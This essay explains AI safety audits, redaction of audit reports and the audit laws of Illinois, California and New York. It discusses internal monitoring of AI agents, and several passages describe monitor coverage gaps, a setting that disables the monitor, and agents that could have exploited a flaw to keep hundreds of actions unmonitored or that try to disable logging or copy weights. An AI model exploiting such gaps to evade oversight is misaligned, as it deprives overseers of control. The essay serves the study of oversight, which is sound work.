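# Redacted public summaries of AI safety audits, and outside assurance of what AI companies report about themselves

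## What companies report about AI safety, and what an audit adds

Companies that build the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) publish a good deal about how they try to keep those models safe. A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A system card, published with a new model, describes the tests the developer ran on it. A risk report gives the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. All of these are self-reports, meaning a company's accounts of its own safety practices or test results. The company decides what goes into them, and outsiders can seldom see the underlying evidence.

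In an audit, an independent outsider with access to non-public material examines that evidence to determine whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets stated requirements. People who will never see the material can then rely on the outsider's conclusion, and the confidence it gives them is called assurance.

Investors rely on financial auditors in much this way, but the practice is new for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote that auditing in the full sense they describe, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have some stake in the idea. Pressure for audits has grown since then. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the largest developers to commission annual audits from 2028.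 According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has agreed with the White House to have its safety controls independently assessed.

Much of what an auditor sees is sensitive, so the published findings are usually redacted, meaning that passages are removed before other people see the report. Whether a redacted summary can inform its readers is a separate question from whether outside assurance really checks what companies say about themselves. An auditor might check everything thoroughly but publish only a short, uninformative summary, or might publish a long and frank account that relies on documents the company selected.

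### One claim in five documents

Suppose an AI developer claims, "We monitor all internal use of our most capable model." Internal use means use by the developer's own staff and by AI agents working for them (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). It matters because a company can use a model internally before outsiders have finished testing it. Some version of the developer's claim appears in five documents. The developer and the details in the table are imaginary.

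| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it contains about the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Engineers and automatic logging systems | Staff, and the auditor in part | Usage logs, settings, and an engineer's note that one research cluster bypasses the monitor |
| Self-report | The company | Anyone | "We monitor all internal use of our most capable model." |
| Full report | The auditor | The company's board and executives, sometimes a regulator | The monitor covered 88 per cent of sessions in March. The rest ran on a named cluster. A named setting turns the monitor off. |
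| Redacted report | The auditor, with passages taken out at the company's request or by the company itself | A regulator, the public or both, depending on the rules | The monitor covered (removed) of sessions in March. The rest ran on (removed). |
| Public summary | The company or the auditor | Anyone | Monitoring covers most internal use. The auditor found a gap and recommended a repair. |

The self-report omits the exceptions that appear in the records. This can happen without anyone lying, because whoever wrote the sentence may never have seen the engineer's note, or may have taken "all internal use" to mean all use through the company's standard tools. The self-report also omits the date and any explanation of what counts as monitoring, such as whether it includes storing every session when no one ever looks at them. Public information about AI systems often has similar gaps. According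 to Brundage and colleagues, it rarely has enough detail for a reader to tell under what conditions a company ran an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system runs "across all standard internal coding agent deployments" and views the whole conversation, including the model's written reasoning. Outside researchers later estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5, or on models at least as strong, was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported in October 2026. These two statements need not conflict, because the survey answer covers only "standard" deployments of coding agents. But a reader who has only the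 survey answer cannot tell how much the word "standard" excludes, and would probably guess less than the researchers found.

The auditor's full report is the only document in the chain that restores detail, because a competent auditor goes back to the records instead of working from the self-report. Where the company wrote "all", the auditor gives a percentage and the month it applies to. The full report still leaves out anything the auditor did not see or could not use. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI announced four embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces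 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance.

Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer at the imaginary developer mentioned the unmonitored cluster in conversation, an auditor under similar terms would know where to look, but could not publish the remark without the developer's attestation or independent evidence. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

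Redaction removes evidence, often for good reason. An intruder could use the name of the cluster or the setting that turns off the monitor. But readers are then left with the auditor's conclusion and without the evidence they need to judge it. Apollo's terms allow for this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that, in return, Apollo may tell the public about the conditions and limitations of its work.

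Some reviewers add a redaction statement, saying whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. This is helpful, but it doesn't account for everything removed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed several companies early in 2026. In a note on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that redactions had removed a number of interesting details supporting the report's key claims, and that these removals had not led to a "qualified" statement or an explicit note elsewhere in the text. Readers can therefore infer from an unqualified statement that the reviewer judged the conclusions to be intact, but not that all the supporting detail is still there.

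The public summary has "most" in place of 88 per cent, and it probably omits the method, the dates and the list of things that the auditor could not examine. In one case, in the summer of 2026, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to study its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose what it redacted. Still, the public learned that agents could have used a flaw in the system to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's survey answer had not included this. OpenAI said that it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators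 had not verified this, so the public had only OpenAI's own report of the repairs.

Who writes the summary also matters. If the company does, the summary is strictly speaking another self-report, this time about an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company might publish the summary, but want the auditor to attest that it is fair. That seems a minimal requirement, since readers have nothing to compare the summary with.

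### What an audit is not

Some outside work on AI safety is easily mistaken for an audit. A capability test, for example, measures what a model can do, such as how well it handles hard problems in virology. The testers need access to the model, and sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities. They do not need the company's usage logs, and their results provide no evidence for or against the company's claim that it monitors all internal use.

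In red teaming, people attack a system on purpose to find weaknesses in its safeguards. A red team at the imaginary developer might discover the setting that turns off the monitor, and so learn that the monitor can fail. The attack wouldn't show what share of ordinary use the monitor covers, which has to be determined from records. An audit may include red teaming. The METR and Redwood exercise, for example, estimated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and also looked for ways around the monitor. An exercise is an audit if its purpose is to determine whether a claim is true or a company meets a requirement, and if the auditors have access to the evidence that could answer that question.

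Payment is a less useful dividing line than one might expect. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. The Illinois law allows auditors to take payment from the developer on the same condition. Even then, an assessor who wants more work or continued access has a reason to be agreeable. Control over publication deserves at least as much attention. OpenAI required its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviewed and approved what they published from their assessments, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

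Some outside reviews come close to being audits. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Its staff trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. The assessors examined non-public evidence behind the company's own account, but only for one experiment on a question that OpenAI had chosen. Their review would not have uncovered a gap in the monitoring of staff.

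A rating also differs from an audit because the people who award it mostly read what companies publish. The clearest example is the index that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in the summer of 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with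 0.33.

The graders could compare safety frameworks, identify those that lacked measurable thresholds, and see that several companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development. They could also see that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They could not see whether a company did what its documents described. The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The survey doesn't solve this problem, because its answers are also self-reports. The graders also can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. For some practices, such as spending on the security of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), there was too little public information to grade any company.

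One of the 37 indicators concerns internal monitoring. The imaginary developer would presumably do fairly well on it, despite having an unmonitored cluster. The graders were comparing companies on the public record, so a good grade does not confirm any particular claim.

### Who may see how much

Three audiences want to know whether the monitoring claim is true, and there are reasons to show each of them a different amount.

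The auditor needs the most access, because an auditor who sees only selected records can vouch only for those records. Companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors, so access comes with physical and legal controls. The METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. Under the Illinois law, the auditor may read unredacted material, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on site.

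The public is at the other end. It includes the people who bear the risk, but also rival companies and anyone who would like to get past the monitor, and anything published reaches all of them. For public readers, Brundage and colleagues propose a standard summary of what the auditor examined and concluded, and how much confidence the work supports. Without a statement of what the auditor examined, someone who read that "monitoring covers most internal use" could not tell whether the auditor had looked at the research cluster.

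People disagree about whether regulators should receive the full audit report. A regulator can compel and punish companies, which an auditor cannot, and it is hard to punish a false claim without seeing the evidence that it is false. But the report could leak from every additional office that holds it, and freedom of information requests may reach government files unless the law exempts them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, with a lightly redacted version for other government bodies. Illinois legislators chose a more restrictive arrangement, in which the developer sends only the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Under that arrangement, the auditor may be the only outsider who has read the complete findings.

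## What the law makes companies publish and lets them withhold

Illinois was the first US state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315, Public Act 104-0538) on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California and New York have no such requirement. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, so no company has yet published a report under it. A few clauses on publication and redaction will determine what outsiders learn from those reports, and some lawyers' summaries of these clauses are less precise than the Act itself.

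### Which companies need an auditor

The duty depends on two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company need not be based in Illinois; according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, it only has to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model partly in the state.

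Only large frontier developers have to commission audits and publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few other basic facts. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue, which is a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded start-up could train a model above the computing threshold, earn very little from it for a year or two, and need no auditor during that time.

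A company that crosses the revenue threshold after the start of 2028 must retain an auditor every year, starting 90 days after it crosses. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Its only deadline is for the company to publish within 30 days after the auditor delivers the report, so the first reports may not be published until late 2028 or even 2029.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while Freeman Mathis & Gary describe it more narrowly, as a check against the developer's own safety framework.

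The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, as are the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore find that a company had substantially complied even if it had failed to report an incident. The failure would count against the company in the audit only if it also violated the company's own framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

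Section 10 also imposes duties beyond the framework. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may redact its published documents only where necessary. If this scope is taken literally, an auditor would have to check whether last year's system cards were misleading and whether the company removed too much from its last audit report. It is unclear whether auditors and the companies paying them will agree to so much.

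Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. It does not require a model to be safe. The company decides what the thresholds are and what happens when a model reaches one, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

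The imaginary developer's monitor covered 88 per cent of internal sessions. The unmonitored cluster is equally dangerous whatever the company's framework promises, but whether it counts as a deviation depends on the framework's wording. If the framework promises to monitor all internal use, the cluster is a deviation, and probably a material one. If it promises only to "maintain monitoring appropriate to the risk", the auditor has to judge whether 88 per cent was appropriate, and the company will argue that it was. If it promises only to review monitoring once a year, and the company held the review, there is no deviation.

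This gives companies a reason to promise less. They may also change a promise between audits, as long as they justify any material change and publish the new framework within 30 days of it. An auditor would then record that the company had followed the required procedure, even if the change weakened its rules. The New York statute is slightly more demanding because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" almost the same list of subjects. An auditor can more easily test how a company handles something than how it approaches it, though a company could write vaguely under either wording.

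The framework is also limited to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A company could therefore receive an excellent audit report even if it treated vulnerable users of its chatbot badly.

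The auditor has the most room for judgement when assessing internal controls, the procedures and responsibilities by which a company makes sure it follows its own rules. The auditor has to assess these in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", and reads the clause as referring to how the company implements its framework. An auditor could ask why nobody stopped engineers from running a cluster without the monitor, and whether the person in charge of monitoring had the power to stop them. A vague framework gives a company less protection against questions like these.

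### From the full report to the company's website

The Act requires the auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend how to correct them. The report must also include an assessment of internal controls, the auditor's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the names of the people involved, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

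The list does not include what the auditor was unable to examine. A description of the information reviewed may hint at it, but a reader who learns that the auditor saw the logs of four clusters cannot tell whether there was a fifth. California has since passed a law, signed in September, that requires AI audit reports to describe matters within their scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

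Within 30 days of receiving the report, an Illinois developer must publish on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The Act does not specify who writes the summary, so the company may write it, and the auditor need not attest that it is fair. This is less worrying because readers can compare the summary with the redacted report. A company would take a considerable risk by writing "most" where the auditor wrote "fewer than half", unless it had also redacted the auditor's phrase.

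The developer decides what to redact, but may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or protecting confidential business information in general. Leaving out confidential business information looks deliberate, because the clause on access lets a developer impose security rules on the auditor to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information". A developer may therefore stop an auditor from copying a document because it is commercially sensitive, but may not redact the auditor's account of it for that reason alone.

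It is less clear how strictly companies will have to observe this. The publication clause permits "appropriate" redactions, while Section 10(g), the general redaction clause, permits "necessary" ones. The natural reading is that a redaction is appropriate if it meets the conditions of Section 10(g), although the publication clause does not refer to them. DLA Piper says developers have discretion. Neither the state nor the auditor has to approve the redactions before the company publishes. The Act also lets a developer impose confidentiality terms, which may keep an auditor from objecting publicly afterwards. The Attorney General can sue a developer that publishes a non-compliant document, but would first have to suspect that something important was missing.

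As one safeguard, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Suppose the imaginary developer removes the name of the unmonitored cluster. It could write "name of a computing cluster, removed for cybersecurity", and few readers would object. If it also removes the figure of 88 per cent, it has to write something like "share of sessions monitored, removed for cybersecurity". Readers then know that the company chose to hide a figure, and they can ask how a percentage would help an intruder. The Act does not require a redaction statement, so no one has to tell readers whether the auditor's conclusions still stand without the missing passages.

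The auditor signs the full report before the company redacts it, which limits the auditor's ability to check the redactions. Even an auditor who read Section 10 broadly could examine them only in the following year's audit, which a different firm might conduct.

The company must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Since the report concerns the company and not one model, the five years presumably begin only when the company has withdrawn its last frontier model. The company must keep other redacted information for only five years. These rules preserve the evidence for anyone who later gains the power to demand it, though they don't directly give the public any information.

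### Can the state read the full report?

The auditor has a right to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, and to all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The state's rights to this material are weaker and less clear.

Under Section 10(d)(4)(A), the state's emergency management agency (the "Agency") and the Attorney General receive the same redacted report that anyone can download. Section 10(d)(4)(B) also requires the developer to give both offices access to the auditor's report "with redactions, upon request", subject to the redactions that Section 10(g) permits. This second requirement is puzzling, because a right to request the redacted report adds nothing if the two offices already have it.

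One reading that gives the clause an effect relies on the word "necessary" in Section 10(g). Whether a redaction is necessary depends on who will read the document. The name of the unmonitored cluster could help an intruder if it appeared on a website, but it is much less dangerous in a government file that only a few officials may open. On this reading, the Agency could request a second copy with fewer redactions, and the developer would have to justify each remaining redaction by the risk of showing officials the text. This seems to me the most sensible reading. A developer could reply that the Act does not require it to prepare two versions, and that "with redactions" means the redactions it has already made.

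The freedom-of-information clauses add to the confusion about whether the state can obtain unredacted audit reports. Section 15(f) exempts five kinds of record from public requests: incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, reports from employees, auditors' working papers, and "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the state possesses. Legislators probably included the last exemption because they thought the state might sometimes hold an unredacted report. Perhaps they expected some developers to hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General to obtain one in a lawsuit. But the wording may also be left over from an earlier draft. The same list refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", but that section has nothing to do with employees, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Given that error, the exemption for unredacted reports is weak evidence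 of the state's powers.

The Act sets up a confidential channel for developers to send the state their own summaries of risk from internal use, and it requires officials to restrict access to people with a specific need to know. Oddly, the state has no clear right to receive an independent auditor's full report on the company in the same way. The usual reason for keeping full reports from regulators is the risk of leaks, and Illinois already has protections that would reduce it.

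Until a court or an amendment settles the question, outsiders should assume that Illinois officials have seen only what is on the company's website.

### Other laws and agreements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, was the model for much of this. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, and it allows redactions on the same grounds as in Illinois. It does not require an audit. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers can confidentially submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

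New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill behind the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. Sources disagree about how long the audit requirement lasted. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the requirements of the bill that passed in June 2025. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still described an annual audit with a redacted public report, but MultiState reports that the final law does not include the audit requirement.

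New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the earlier article with one that has no audit section. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Audits were not among those measures. The new text also omits another duty that Davis Wright Tremaine had listed, which was to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials. Section 10(d)(4) would be much clearer if Illinois legislators had copied that clause for audit reports.

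Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Another bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373*, would bring back outside checks, which it calls third-party verification. The verifier would see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and everything it submits to the state's new AI office. Until 2029, developers could choose their own verifier, within limits.

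California took a different route in September 2026 with two laws about the people who check AI companies. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that a state agency designates as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by the start of 2028 and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law explicitly does not require any company to hire one of these bodies or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework.

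SB 813 requires the verification bodies to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance. These reports give the public a way to judge the verifiers. The verifiers do not have to report what they found at any company, and the public has no right to those findings under SB 813. They may redact their reports on the familiar grounds, but must describe and justify what they remove from any version they publish.

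AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs for compliance with state law must first register with the same agency. Auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require any of it to be published. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires an audit, so frontier developers in California can choose not to have one.

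In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The Code, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risks send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish only summaries, and only as far as these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken the companies' safeguards. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators test the model but do not check whether the company followed its framework, so their work is closer to a capability test than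 to an audit.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord that no one can enforce in court. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is unclear who would receive the auditors' findings or whether the public would see any of them.

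| Law or agreement | Is there an audit? | Who receives the full text? | What does the public get? | Who decides on redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer. The state gets a redacted copy, and possibly a fuller one on request | A summary and the redacted report | The developer, on listed grounds |
| California SB 53 | No | No audit report. The state gets confidential summaries of internal-use risk | The developer's framework and transparency reports | The developer, on listed grounds |
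| New York RAISE Act (2026 text) | No | No audit report. The state gets confidential summaries of internal-use risk | The developer's framework and transparency reports | The developer, on listed grounds |
| California SB 813 | Only if a company wants one | No rule for findings | No right to findings | The verifier, for its yearly report on itself |
| California AB 1405 | No duty to have one. Auditors must register from 2029 | The audited company | A register of auditors | No rule for audit reports |
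| EU Code of Practice | No, but outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | The AI Office receives the developer's own reports | Summaries, where necessary | The developer |
| White House accord | Yes, voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only Illinois gives the public a right to read an auditor's own words, even in redacted form. The EU's regulator sees far more than the public does, but it sees the company's account. None of these laws or agreements clearly gives a regulator an independent auditor's complete findings.

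Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state Act if the Agency has designated that document as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, so a voluntary accord would probably not qualify. The state's own audit clause is less demanding because it doesn't cover the duty to report incidents.

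### The argument over mandatory audits

The basic case for legal requirements is that a company that publishes a frank account of its weaknesses bears the embarrassment, while other people get most of the benefit. MultiState reports that California's expert working group on AI policy made a version of this argument when it recommended third-party audits, writing that commercial incentives will not match public welfare without transparency and independent risk assessment. New York's legislators found that developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The legislators used this finding to justify mandatory disclosure. It supports mandatory audits at least as well, because requiring every company to publish a framework does not show that any company follows its own.

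Companies sometimes let outsiders find embarrassing flaws even when no law requires it. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found serious flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a voluntary exercise. But OpenAI chose to take part, and a company with worse monitoring could have declined. The same problem applies to SB 813, which will presumably attract the companies that expect to do well.

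Opponents argue that audits are premature. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative told legislators at a hearing on AB 1405 that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks, and that a register of auditors without clear standards would "breed distrust". The wording of the statutes gives this some support. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that suits accountancy, where such standards exist. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An earlier draft of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write standards, including advanced ones for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final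 law dropped the commission and left the agency to identify existing standards.

Supporters can reply that standards usually grow out of practice, and that waiting for them may mean waiting indefinitely. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the same hearing that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison is imperfect, since financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that somebody else wrote. A better reply is that an auditor deciding whether a company monitored all internal use, as its framework promised, needs rules about evidence and sampling but no agreed theory of how much monitoring is safe. The lack of standards is therefore a weaker objection to the Illinois audit than to an audit of whether a model is safe. The Illinois audit still has the general weakness of compliance audits, which is that the company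 sets its own test.

The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. An Illinois auditor needs experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Many people with that expertise work for the developers, or did until recently, and California's 12-month rule will exclude some of them from the audits where they know most. A start date of 2028 gives new firms some time to form. AB 1405 also makes it easier for licensed accountants to become auditors, by accepting their profession's own standards in place of several of its requirements. For example, other auditors must assign a team that collectively has the necessary expertise, but licensed accountants can comply with their profession's rules on competence instead. This would certainly increase the number of auditors,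 but it is less certain that a firm of accountants could tell that a monitor had missed an important kind of misbehaviour.

The objection about cost has the least evidence behind it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the auditor register. That is a lot for a register, but it covers only the state's work of keeping track of auditors, not the audits themselves. The final law lets the agency recover reasonable administrative costs through fees, and Illinois also charges large developers for running its Act. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies the expense of audits. That expense would be a much greater burden for a developer just above the threshold than for OpenAI, particularly if a good audit costs about the same at both.

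Companies also fear that auditors will leak their secrets. Illinois lets them limit note-taking and off-site work, which makes leaks less likely but can weaken the audit, because an auditor without notes has trouble checking a conclusion later or defending it if the company disputes it. These limits may also conflict with California's rules. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, while Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to retain any materials. To satisfy both states with a single audit, a firm would need the developer to let it keep that documentation, which Illinois does not require.

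Some people who want AI companies to be safer may worry instead that an audit will serve mainly as legal cover. An early draft of SB 813 shows why. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model before it caused an injury, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The injured person would then have had to prove otherwise, probably without access to the evidence the certifier had seen. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant in such a case but does not decide it. Illinois has no comparable clause, so a developer there can still show a jury a favourable report, and the other side can ask to see the passages the developer removed.

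## Settling what is audited, by whom and with what access

Before an audit starts, the developer and the auditor have to agree on what the auditor will examine, who will do the work and who will pay for it. They also have to settle which records, systems and staff the auditor may consult and what the auditor may publish. These terms limit what the final report can contain. For example, an auditor who agreed to look only at a company's standard coding tools cannot report whether the company monitored a separate research cluster.

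### Turning a promise into claims that could be false

An auditor can test a claim only if some evidence could show that it is false. Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague for this, so the auditor first has to settle which models, systems or people each promise covers, what period it applies to, what counts as meeting it, and what evidence would show that it was not met.

Suppose the imaginary developer's framework has the vaguer wording "maintain monitoring appropriate to the risk". No log entry could show a breach of this, but whoever wrote it presumably had some practice in mind, and an auditor can ask what it was. The auditor might draw three claims from the answers.

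| Claim | Subject | Period | Criterion | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every session on the most capable model, by staff or by agents, on any cluster | January to March | The monitor received the session | A session in a cluster's own usage log that is missing from the monitor's log |
| Follow-up | Every alert that the monitor marked as serious | January to March | A member of staff read the session within 24 hours | An alert with a late reading, or no record of one |
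| Detection | Test sessions in which an agent tries to turn off logging or copy the model's weights | One week in March | The monitor raised an alert in at least 90 per cent of them | More than one test session in ten without an alert |

The developer's monitor covered 88 per cent of sessions in March, so the first claim is false. The other two could still be true. A company that could have only one of the three audited would be tempted to choose detection, and the report would be accurate and fairly reassuring even though the monitor had not covered 12 per cent of sessions.

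The last column takes the most work. To test coverage, the auditor needs a list of clusters from a source outside the monitoring team, perhaps the finance department's computing bills, because the monitoring team's own list will leave out any cluster the team doesn't know about. To test detection, the auditor needs test sessions that the monitor's designers have not seen, because they may have tuned the monitor to catch the ones they know.

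Deciding who sets the figure of 90 per cent is also awkward. If the auditor sets it, the company can fairly object that it never promised that figure, but a company that sets its own may choose one it knows it can reach. A reasonable compromise is for the company to commit to a figure in writing before the tests begin, and for the auditor to publish it with the result so that readers can decide whether it was too low. If the company refuses to commit to a figure, the auditor can report that the promise was too vague to test.

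Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent. Much of the gap therefore comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

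The 18 per cent figure reflects subjects that frameworks leave out as well as those they treat vaguely, so it is not the share of companies' promises that an auditor could test. The researchers measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The benchmark is also partly their own. They did the work at SaferAI, which had rated frameworks before, and one of them was the lead author of the earlier paper that supplied their criteria.

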